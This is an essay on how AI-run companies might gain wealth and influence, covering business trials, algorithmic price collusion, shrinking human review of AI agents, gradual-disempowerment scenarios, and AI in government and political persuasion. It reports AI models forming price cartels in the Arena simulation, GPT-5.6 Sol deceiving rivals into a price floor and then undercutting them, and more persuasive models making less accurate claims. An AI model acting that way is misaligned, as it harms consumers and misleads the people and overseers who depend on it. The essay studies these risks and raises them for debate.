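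Three days is too short to judge a business. A new shop run by a capable person will often lose money in its first week because it has to pay for advertising before anyone has heard of it. Some of those customers later return without seeing another advertisement. Fable had no chance during the trial to benefit from repeat orders, or to drop its worst idea and put the money into its best one. The trial also took place in the weeks before Christmas, which would have helped a Santa business and may have made advertising more expensive for the other businesses.

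The sample is small too. A single business accounts for half of Fable's total loss and another for more than half of Astra's, so the gap between these two models could easily be due to chance. Neon's losses were more consistently large. No humans took part with the same budget and deadline, and people might have lost money as well. On the other hand, the reported losses leave out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish.

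The trial showed that a general-purpose model can think of a business, set it up and sell to strangers within days. None of the 15 businesses made a positive return, so they give no value of r for the formula. Other evidence suggests that the models still fall short of a good employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the ordinary work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard the group expects of its staff.

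### Rivals with the same model

Suppose the next generation of models does make money. A shop with a gifted human manager has an advantage that its rivals can't easily copy, but a shop usually rents its AI manager from a developer, and its rivals can rent the same one.

The Project Deal experiment measured what a better model is worth in bargaining. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude which of their belongings they would sell and what they would like to buy. AI agents then haggled on their behalf, with $100 each to spend, and could not consult them during the bargaining. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for goods ranging from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls. The employees exchanged the goods afterwards.

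Anthropic also ran copies of the market in which each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus got $2.68 more for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These are large differences, since the median price was $12. One broken folding bike went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People with the weaker model mostly did not notice, and they rated their deals as fair as everyone else did. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference to the prices it got.

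A company with the best model could therefore take a little extra from each trade without annoying anyone. But the advantage depends on the other side having a worse model. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and only $18.63 from buyers who also had Opus. Leads between models also tend to be short. Trend lines for Vending-Bench 2 put the best Chinese models about 111 days behind the best Western ones. The fastest path in the table above takes 14 years, so a company that relied on such a lead would have to renew it more than forty times in a row.

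A developer could avoid this by keeping its best model to itself and trading with it. It would give up the fees that other companies would have paid to use the model, so trading would have to earn more than those fees to be worthwhile. The developer's owners would then have first claim on the profits.

Competition also reduces what each seller can earn. In a version of the vending simulation called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another. GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530 there in September 2026, 27% less than on its own. Grok 4.7 made 25% less and Claude Opus 5.5 made 12% less. Earlier models also earned less than on their own in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol finished a round with about $7,400 and Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000, according to TechFeed. Economists would expect a drop, though its size depends on how the simulation divides up the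 customers.

Sellers of the same product can lose their profits by undercutting each other. If two vending machines sell the same drink at $2.15 and each bottle costs the owners $1.50, either owner can take most of the customers by charging $2.14. The other then has a reason to charge $2.13. If nothing stops the process, the price falls until it barely covers costs, and neither seller has much profit left to reinvest. Near-identical AI systems should be especially prone to this, since they see the same opportunity at the same time and none of them has better information or lower costs.

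### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can avoid this outcome and keep prices high if each expects the others to punish a price cut. A seller who knows that undercutting will start a price war may decide that a day of extra sales isn't worth it. Human sellers often find it hard to establish such an arrangement without talking to one another, but it may be easier for software.

The economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello tested whether pricing programs would learn to collude in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. In each round, a program received the previous round's prices, chose a new price from a short list, and then received a record of its profit. It chose largely at random at first, then gradually chose the most profitable prices more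 often. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

With two sellers, profits typically settled 70 to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The economists then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its own price in response, and over the next several rounds both prices went back up. The programs had learned to punish undercutting temporarily, which is how a human cartel holds together. Profits were lower with three or four sellers but remained well above the competitive level.

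These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, which is too long for a real shop to wait. Language models largely avoid this problem because their training already includes a good deal of information about business. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, 2024) found that agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in the instructions affected how high the prices went, even though none of the instructions mentioned collusion. An owner could therefore benefit from high prices without intending to.

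German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, provide some evidence from real markets. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu found that where two stations competed only with each other, margins rose if both appeared to have adopted the software, but not if only one had. They had to infer which stations used it from changes in how they set prices, so the result is less certain than one from an experiment. But it fits the explanation that the programs learned to avoid undercutting each other.

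The law may not forbid pricing programs from separately learning to keep prices high. The main US statute against price-fixing, the Sherman Act, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and courts have long held that a company may watch its rivals' prices and independently decide to match them. A price-fixing violation under European law also requires an agreement or some form of coordination between companies. Two programs that learn separately may involve neither. A California law in force since January 2026 targets pricing algorithms that competitors share, so it doesn't cover sellers whose separate systems arrive at the same result. If the kitchen-equipment wholesaler and her main rival each used a separate system, restaurants might pay more for ovens for years without either owner breaking the law or knowing why margins had improved.

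Companies that openly agreed on a price would commit a crime in the United States, and they would have trouble blaming their AI agents for it. In February 2026 Futurism reported that a cartel organised by Claude in the Arena had raised the price of bottled water to $3. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes a later game in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to sell drinks for no less than $2.15, then lowered its own price to $2.14 as soon as they accepted.

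Training may be able to prevent open agreements to collude. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games, while its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. But a model that refuses to discuss prices with a rival may still learn not to undercut that rival. Investigators would then have no emails as evidence and would need to compare the company's prices with its costs over a long period to detect a problem.

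Quiet coordination of this kind is the most plausible way for AI-run companies to keep high profits while competing with one another. But high prices attract new sellers, and each additional seller makes the coordination harder to maintain. Human-run companies that use pricing software also benefit, so the coordination wouldn't necessarily widen the gap between r and g.

### Keeping the money and reinvesting it

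Profits belong to the company, and its owners can usually take them out. The wholesaler's owner probably lives on hers. Suppose that an AI-run company earns 25% a year on its wealth while other wealth grows by 5%. If it keeps all its profits, its share of all wealth rises from one millionth to half in 69 years. If the owners withdraw half the profits, the company grows by 12.5% a year and the same rise takes 184 years. If they withdraw four-fifths, it grows by 5%, the same as other wealth, and its share stays constant.

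Owners sometimes let a company keep its profits instead of paying them out. Amazon went more than two decades without paying a dividend, and its shareholders did very well. Investors might give an AI-run company the same freedom if it had a record of using money well. Companies that reinvest also tend to outgrow those that don't. The owners could still change their minds, as long as they kept their legal rights and could use them.

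Developers and computing companies also take a share. In the Bottleneck trial, the agents spent about $2,800 on using the models and $360 on everything else. Fees vary widely between models. A simulated year of running a vending machine cost $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which scored 93% as much. Competition between developers should keep fees down, but a company that depended on one developer's model might be charged more as its profits rose.

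Reinvesting profits is harder than the vending scores suggest. Astra turned $500 into $15,515 in a year, a 31-fold increase, but it couldn't repeat that growth by reinvesting the money. The simulation has one machine in one place, and extra stock wouldn't bring in enough customers. A real owner could buy a second machine, but the best locations are taken first, and a hundredth machine would probably earn less than the first.

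AI-run companies may reach this limit later than others. A chain of shops often grows only as fast as it can find good managers, whereas a company can run another copy of an AI manager whenever it can pay for the computing. That would help it expand across many towns or trades while each one was still profitable. Its competitors would benefit from AI managers in the same way, and the company would still need premises, goods and customers, which it can't copy.

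Growth in the whole economy also limits the fastest paths. Suppose AI systems controlled half of all wealth, and their half was still growing by 105% a year while the other half grew by 5%. Total wealth would then be growing by 55% a year, while the world economy has rarely grown by more than about 5%. AI might speed up growth enormously by doing research and building factories without waiting for human workers. Without that speedup, the gap could last only if AI-run companies were taking wealth from everyone else, which would give people a strong reason to intervene long before the 14 years were over.

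The formula counts only growth from profits, but AI systems can also gain control of existing wealth. If owners handed AI managers control of companies holding one thousandth of all wealth, the time AI systems would still need to reach half of all wealth would fall from 69 years to 35, assuming a 20-point gap.

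## How does decision-making inside companies pass to AI systems?

An AI system can come to run much of a company while the owners keep every share. This usually happens as people check its work less and less closely. Suppose the AI agent at the kitchen-equipment wholesaler starts by drafting purchase orders, and the buyer reads each one and corrects one in five. A year later the agent has improved and the buyer corrects one in fifty. Reading fifty orders to find one mistake is dull, so the buyer starts to glance at the total and click "approve". The agent now decides what the firm buys, although the buyer's name is still on every order.

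The later steps take longer. A buyer who no longer works out what to order gradually forgets which suppliers miss delivery dates in December, and new recruits never learn it. Even a careful reviewer then catches few of the agent's mistakes. To return the decisions to a person, the firm would have to hire an experienced buyer and pay for months of slower work while its competitors carried on as before. All of this can happen even if the agent never seeks authority and isn't better than the buyer at the whole job.

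Medicine provides some evidence that people lose skills in this way. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain part of the drop.

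### How closely people check AI agents

Programmers were the first large group to hand work to AI agents, so the best figures come from them. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code, its programming agent, accept 93% of the prompts that ask them to permit an action. That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, since careful readers might accept as many if nearly all the actions were fine. The software developer Simon Willison considers "confirmation fatigue" a real problem, though, and doubts that people who must click "OK" every few steps will keep an agent safe. He prefers Anthropic's auto mode, in which software decides whether an action can go ahead, so a company that switches to it delegates approval as well as the work. Willison notes that auto mode would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases.

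Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions, shows that people let Claude Code work more independently as they gain experience with it. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the figure was over 40%. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so part of the rise may come from users who wanted to give it more independence from the start but took a while to change the settings.

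The same users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic attributes this to users no longer approving each step and instead watching for trouble. That is plausible, and it may be better supervision than clicking through prompts, but it depends on someone noticing the problem in time and knowing enough to recognise it. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied a correction or missing technical context. In 17%, they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

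Anthropic also examined about a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. These figures are reassuring, but they rely on Claude's classifications, which could not account for every safeguard. Human involvement was lower for the most complex tasks (67%), which are the hardest to check, than for the simplest (87%). Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where a company can usually restore an earlier version of a file. A company can also lose the ability to take back control even when every action is reversible. The wholesaler, for example, could cancel any one of its agent's orders but would no longer have the buyer who knew how to place them.

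### Authority with and without a title

Figures for how much work AI does can overstate how much it decides. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that engineers still had to approve it. In October, Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer them or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The remaining 12% or so better indicates how much the laboratory had fully handed over to AI.

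OpenAI's agents have also had mixed results. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they finished 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models). The company still described humans as central to AI development.

Some AI agents have a manager's authority without being called managers. DeepMind's research chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in November 2026 that agents there control part of the laboratory's computing budget, choose which experiments to run for the next Gemini model, and carry them out. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the laboratory keeps the agents' reasoning visible to humans and has not said how large their share of the budget is. Computing is among an AI laboratory's scarcest resources, so control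 of even a modest share would be a significant transfer of authority. The laboratory can presumably withdraw the budget at any time.

Other companies have announced senior titles for AI systems that carried much less authority. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, said it had appointed an algorithm to its board, but the law did not recognise it as a director. The Chinese games company NetDragon named an AI system as rotating chief executive of a subsidiary in 2022, but human directors remained legally in charge. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund went further in 2025 and said that an AI system would have a vote on its board, although human directors could outvote it.

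A useful test for telling authority from publicity is whether the system's decision takes effect if no human does anything. An experiment that a DeepMind agent has chosen and can pay for will run unless someone stops it, while a board member's opinion has no effect until enough other directors agree.

### Why two careful firms might both stop checking

A company might want to keep human review but feel unable to afford it. Suppose firms A and B compete for the same customers, and each must decide whether people will keep checking its AI agent's decisions. The table shows their yearly profits in millions of dollars.

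| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
| **A drops review** | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

If B keeps review, A can earn 14 by dropping it, because A then works faster and charges less. If B drops review, A earns 7 by dropping it too and only 4 by keeping it. A therefore does better without review whatever B does, and B is in the same position. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both drop review and earn 7 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept it.

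In this version, customers and bystanders bear the cost of the agents' mistakes. Suppose instead that a firm without review pays for its own agent's mistakes, which cost an average of c million dollars a year, and that review would have caught them all. Dropping review then earns the firm 14 − c if its rival keeps review and 7 − c if its rival drops it too.

- If c is more than 4, each firm does better with review whatever the other does, so both keep it. At c = 5, for example, a firm that dropped review would earn 9 instead of 10, or 2 instead of 4.
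- If c is between 3 and 4, one firm drops review and the other keeps it.
- If c is less than 3, both still drop it.

The size of c depends on what the firm expects to pay, which may be far less than the harm. If a mistake that does $100 million of damage has a 5% chance of happening each year, and the firm always pays in full, c is 5 and the firms keep review. If victims can trace only half of such mistakes to the firm, c falls to 2.5 and both firms drop review. Limited liability also lowers c. At the same 5% risk, a firm with only $40 million to lose faces an average cost of at most $2 million a year, however much damage its agent does.

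Better AI also lowers c by making mistakes rarer. Dropping review may then make sense, because review costs money and customers share in the savings. But the firm may no longer have anyone who can tell whether the agent still makes as few mistakes after the market changes or the vendor updates the model.

Firms that compete for many years could keep human review of AI decisions even without liability, much as rival sellers can keep prices high when each expects the others to punish a price cut. If firm A drops review, it gains 4 in the first year, but once firm B follows, A earns 3 less every year than if both had kept it. Neither firm can easily see whether the other's staff read what they approve, however, so both might still require approval but let staff stop reading.

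AI developers say they face a similar problem with the pace of their own research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published a statement whose signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. The signatories warn that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them, and that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They have an interest in presenting the race as outside their control, but their account fits the table well.

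### Do liability, insurance and customers reward oversight?

Review may not disappear, because many companies already have strong reasons to keep checking what their AI agents do. A company is responsible for its agents' actions, its insurer may ask how it supervises them, and customers may leave if the service gets worse.

The best evidence on what companies actually do comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which uses records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 companies. The companies adopted AI tools at different times, so the two economists could compare early adopters with companies that had not yet started. AI agents made programmers more productive, but much of the gain never reached the finished software because code waited for human review. Review times rose by 49% and requests for revisions nearly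 doubled, according to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a report on the study from the French site Developpez.com.

Reviewers who ask for more changes are not approving out of habit, so these companies had not reached the stage of the wholesaler's buyer. They also kept review even though it offset much of what they had gained from AI. But a manager who sees finished code waiting in a queue has a strong reason to shorten the queue, and the easiest way is to review less. The records don't show whether the companies kept review because they feared lawsuits or because the agents wrote bad code. If bad code was the reason, review could shrink as the models improve.

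Liability has had uneven effects. Air Canada had to pay only about C$650 for its chatbot's mistake. Deloitte lost more in 2025, when it agreed to refund part of a fee of about A$440,000 for a report it had prepared for the Australian government with the help of AI. It might have lost nothing if an academic had not noticed that the report cited works that did not exist.

Insurance can raise or lower c. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. A company with such an exclusion would pay for its agent's mistakes itself, which would raise c. A policy that covered those mistakes for a flat premium would lower c. To reward oversight, an insurer would have to charge less to companies that review their agents' work well, and it would need a way to tell good review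 from approving everything without checking.

Customers can sometimes force a company to bring back human workers. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had said that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 it started recruiting people again after its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered quality. Klarna could reverse the change because unhappy customers complain at once and new staff can learn the work in weeks.

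Together these cases support the opposing view for work whose mistakes affect the company quickly, as faulty software and rude customer service do. They support it much less where the harm is slow or spread thinly across many people. If an AI system that screens job applicants slightly favors the wrong ones, the company may not find out for years, and the rejected applicants may never find out.

### From one company to a whole economy

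Several writers have asked what would happen if nearly every company went through this process. Scott Alexander's 2016 Slate Star Codex essay *Ascended Economy?* starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with business software, and each change raises profits. Then an automated investment fund buys its shares, and the only customers left are other automated companies whose trucks need batteries. An economy made up of such companies could grow very fast without serving any human purpose.

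The scenario assumes that machines can replace investors and customers as well as staff, and Alexander raises good objections to this assumption. The earliest companies must sell to people, later ones must sell to companies that sell to people, and tracing any company's ownership far enough should lead to human shareholders. A loop of companies without humans would have to form by accident. For example, a mining-robot company might accept payment in steel while a steel company accepts payment in mining robots.

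Alexander also suggests that purposes could drift when many layers of companies separate production from the people it serves. As a rough illustration, if each layer preserved 99% of the previous layer's goals, a hundred layers would preserve only about 37% of the original ones. Real companies at every layer have customers who can refuse to pay, which should correct much of this drift. The essay's real example of an accidental loop is two pricing programs that raised the price of a book about fly genetics to more than $20 million on Amazon. One program kept its price slightly below the second's, while the second kept its price about 27% above the first's. The loop ended when people noticed it, and it never produced any income. Alexander did not expect an ascended economy to arrive, because he thought superintelligent AI would probably appear first and change everything.

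Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, relies more on competition. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a scenario in which software that advises managers becomes good enough to replace them. Companies that hesitate to make the switch fall behind. The most automated ones trade mainly with each other and form what Critch calls a "production web", which no longer needs outside supplies. Board members can't tell whether their companies still serve people. Courts offer little help because the companies sell plenty of cheap goods and nobody can prove harm. Eventually the web uses up land, water and air that humans need to survive.

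Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, until countries with looser rules grow richer and the stricter ones loosen theirs. Every version ends the same way because competition rewards whoever takes the next step toward automation. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there even if the person in front changes or someone wanders off for a while. Correcting a single company would therefore achieve little, so Critch recommends also reducing the competitive pressure.

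The two-firm game supports the early part of this story, but the later part needs stronger assumptions. It assumes that governments fail to keep up in every important country, and that companies keep expanding production after this stops benefiting their shareholders. If AI managers did what shareholders wanted, their company would not destroy the air those shareholders breathe, at least if the shareholders could see it happening and agree to stop.

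In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly and badly for the goals they really care about. A police force can learn by experiment how to reduce the number of reported crimes, but one effective way is to discourage people from reporting them. AI makes this kind of search far more powerful. In the scenario described in the first half of the essay, company profits come to depend on manipulating customers, and investors own valuable shares but have advisers who merely convince them that their money is having an effect. People fix the measures for a while, but the system eventually becomes too complicated for them to understand what needs fixing.

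This scenario could happen without competition becoming any fiercer. It requires only that AI make measurable goals easier to pursue than other goals, as a reply in the discussion of *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI* explains. It does assume that AI helps much less with judging results than with producing them, which is doubtful in areas where checking an answer is easier than finding it. So far, though, agents at the companies in Chen and Stratton's study have produced code faster than anyone could judge it.

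Christiano's essay then describes a separate scenario in which AI systems seek influence for themselves. In the comments, Christiano wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He accepted that the period described in the essay's first half might be short, but thought it was people's last chance to change the outcome. The researcher Carl Shulman doubted that such an in-between world could last. He argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and undo the manipulation, and that if they had already lost the power to do so, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future.

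## How could AI systems gain a say in government and public opinion?

Government offices can hand work to AI systems as gradually as companies do. AI systems can also affect governments from outside, by directing a company's political spending or by changing what voters think. In each case, the operator usually decides what the system is for. The system's own tendencies, which may be unintended, matter most where the operator leaves choices to the system.

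### Advising officials

Few laws stop officials from asking chatbots for advice, and some senior politicians do. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. In Britain, *New Scientist* used freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on.

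An adviser who chooses the options can largely determine a decision even when someone else makes the final choice. Suppose a health minister must pick one of 20 sites for a hospital and asks an AI system for a shortlist of three. If the system's ranking is unrelated to the minister's preferences, the shortlist has a 15% chance of including the minister's favourite site. On average, the site the minister likes most on the shortlist will be about their fifth choice of the 20. The minister still chooses freely among the three and has no reason to feel overruled if they never see the other 17.

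A real system would match the minister's wishes much better than this, and civil servants have always had the same power. But a minister usually has several civil servants, who disagree with one another and whose opinions the minister gets to know over time. If every department consults the same model, its advice will have the same omissions everywhere.

How far a model's own opinions affect its advice depends on the subject. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) compared how strongly advice leaned towards the user's position and towards the model's own. Advice leaned most towards the model's view on moral questions and least on public policy, where answers largely followed the user. On policy questions, the GPT, Qwen and Ministral models amplified the user's lean, while Sonnet and Muse tended to reach no conclusion. Grok 4.6 was the exception, since its own opinion affected its advice about as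 much as the user's did. A minister with a firm policy would therefore mostly get better arguments for it, while one who asked an open question about assisted dying might get more of the model's own view.

### Drafting laws and deciding cases

A legislature can lawfully pass a text written by an AI system, just as it can one written by a person. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance written by ChatGPT that stopped the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, revealed its origin only afterwards. By his account, ChatGPT had added a 30-day deadline for replacing the meters, which he had not requested. The addition was small and probably sensible, but the councillors voted for it without knowing that it came from an AI system.

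Governments have since made larger plans. The United Arab Emirates set up an office in 2025 to draft and amend laws with AI, which it expects will make lawmaking up to 70% faster. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft federal regulations. Officials would still review the drafts, but because the main attraction is speed, they could face the same pressure as companies to review less.

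The law is stricter about decisions on individual cases. Australia's social security law lets a computer program make these decisions and treats each one as a decision of the official in charge. That did not make the Robodebt scheme lawful. The scheme estimated people's fortnightly income by averaging their yearly income, and the government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people before it conceded that the method had no legal basis. Robodebt used a simple formula that officials had chosen, so the government was at fault. A trained model could make errors that no official had chosen, and those errors would be harder to find.

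European law partly recognises the power of an adviser. With some exceptions, the EU's data protection rules give people a right to avoid fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A German credit agency, SCHUFA, argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an AI system that recommends whom to refuse a benefit could count as the decision-maker, even if an official signs every letter. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out that US agencies increasingly use AI to interpret and carry out policy, while the standards for delegation and judicial review still assume human officials.

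### Albania's AI minister

Albania has given an AI system the most senior government title so far. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, named a system called Diella as minister for public procurement, the buying of goods and services with public money. The decree made Rama responsible for the virtual minister, so a human still held the legal authority. According to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026), Diella began as a chatbot that Albania's information society agency built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Rama presented Diella as a way to end corruption in tenders. A year later, investigators were examining the agency that built Diella over alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

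Diella does not yet award contracts. In the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government account of the new procurement system, Rama says work on building it is only about to start. Diella would assemble a file on each business from more than 40 public registers, which would spare bidders much paperwork. It would also oversee technical specifications, price limits and the evaluation of bids, while humans would still make the decisions. The agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that the economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by autumn of the following year. 24 ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that Rama has also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni.

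The tasks planned for Diella would give it more influence than its title does, because a specification can rule out most suppliers before anyone compares their bids. For example, if a tender for ambulances requires an engine that only one manufacturer makes, the official who signs the contract has little left to decide. A system that learned from past tenders might reproduce specifications that suited earlier winners, even if nobody instructed it to favour them.

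AI systems have also stood for election, at least in name. *Synthetic political actors* describes how such projects, once mostly art or protest, have begun to contest elections and mobilise voters. In Britain's 2024 general election, a chatbot called "AI Steve" won 179 votes in Brighton. The legal candidate was Steve Endacott, a businessman who had promised to follow policies that voters worked out with the chatbot.

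### Lobbying and political spending

In the United States, a company can take part in politics without its managers running for office. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the government may not limit what companies spend independently on political speech. A later ruling the same year led to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates.

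Suppose the kitchen-equipment wholesaler, an American corporation with an American owner, lets its AI agent spend the firm's money on politics. The agent works out that a candidate for Congress who wants tax breaks for new restaurants would be good for sales.

| What the agent could try | Lawful for the firm? | What the public would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Give money to the candidate's campaign | No, federal law bans corporate contributions to candidates | Nothing, unless someone exposed it |
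| Buy advertisements without consulting the campaign | Yes, with no upper limit | The firm's name on the advertisement; above a low threshold, a report to the election regulator |
| Give to a super PAC | Yes, with no upper limit | The super PAC must generally name the firm as a donor |
| Give to a non-profit group that also campaigns | Yes, though politics can't be the group's main purpose | Often nothing |
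| Write to members of Congress about a bill | Yes | Possibly nothing, if no human lobbyist is involved |

The agent could not get around these rules by setting up a chain of companies to hide where a donation came from, because federal law bans contributions in someone else's name.

The last row of the table depends on how the Lobbying Disclosure Act defines a lobbyist. Under the act, a company has to register if a lobbyist who works for it contacts officials and it spends enough on lobbying. The act defines a lobbyist as an individual, and excludes anyone who spends less than a fifth of their working time for that client on lobbying. An AI agent is not an individual, so if one wrote to every office in Congress while an employee supervised it for an hour a week, the company might never have to register. Courts do not appear to have tested this reading, and Congress could close the gap by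 changing the definition.

A company with no owners would have a weaker claim to these freedoms. The court in *Citizens United* defended corporate speech partly because companies are associations of citizens, which Bayern's memberless LLC would not be. But the court also relied on the public's interest in hearing political speech from any source, which would apply equally to such a company.

Foreign-money rules would still bind an AI-run company. A foreign national may not spend money on US elections or take part in a company's decisions about such spending. If a foreign developer instructed its model to favour certain candidates, and an American company's agent then spent money on them, the developer would probably be breaking the law. The law is much less clear if the model merely acquired a political leaning during training abroad. *Algorithmic Foreign Influence* (Toma, 2025) describes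 the same problem with the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which covers those who act under a foreign principal's "direction or control" and so would not cover a leaning that nobody ordered. The paper proposes a new legal category defined by a system's effects, so that disclosure would not depend on anyone's intent. That category could be too broad, because almost any popular foreign website has some effect on public debate.

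So far, human owners have directed the political money from AI companies. In February 2026 a group backed by Anthropic began advertising in New Jersey in favour of AI regulation, while investors and an OpenAI co-founder funded a rival group that opposes strict state rules. An AI agent's own tendencies would matter more if a company told it to look after the firm's interests in Congress and gave it no further instructions. The agent would then choose the bills, allies and arguments, and an owner who read only a monthly statement would see little more than the amounts spent.

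*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point, so even unlimited advertising may change few votes. Lobbying may achieve more, since a minor clause in a tax bill can matter a great deal to one firm and go unnoticed by everyone else. But companies with human managers can advertise and lobby too, and the largest already have good lobbyists. AI agents would help smaller companies most, by making it cheap to follow every bill and write to every legislator.

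### Persuasion in experiments

US federal law does not generally stop a chatbot from recommending a candidate. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* supports a bill against knowingly distributing deceptive AI-generated material about federal candidates, but the bill would not cover an honest answer that favored one side. The EU's AI Act classifies systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, but that category would not obviously include a general assistant that influences votes unintentionally.

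*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on political persuasion, with 76,977 responses. British adults talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 political issues. On average, a conversation of about nine minutes moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a control group. Conversations with OpenAI's models were 41 to 52% more persuasive than 200-word messages from the same models. A month later, 36 to 42% of the effect remained.

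The models persuaded people mainly by supplying facts. Instructing a model to supply facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, and training a model with ten times as much computing added about 1.6 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the user's mind most, and sent that one. This made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, so a group would not need a large company's resources to build a similarly persuasive system.

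The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When told to rely on facts, the newer version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims may not have made it more persuasive, because telling another model to invent information did not make that model more persuasive. Models that make a great many claims may be less accurate because they run out of true ones.

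A developer could make a model considerably more persuasive without intending to and without any operator asking for it. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although both were probably the same size, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. The difference came from the later stages of training, which OpenAI presumably carried out to make a better assistant.

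Opinions about well-known candidates are harder to change. Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and published the results in *Nature*. Vargiu and Nai report that a conversation with a chatbot raised support for the candidate it favored by two to three points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. People who had opposed the candidate shifted more than existing supporters. The effect reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, on which most people had probably heard fewer arguments. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

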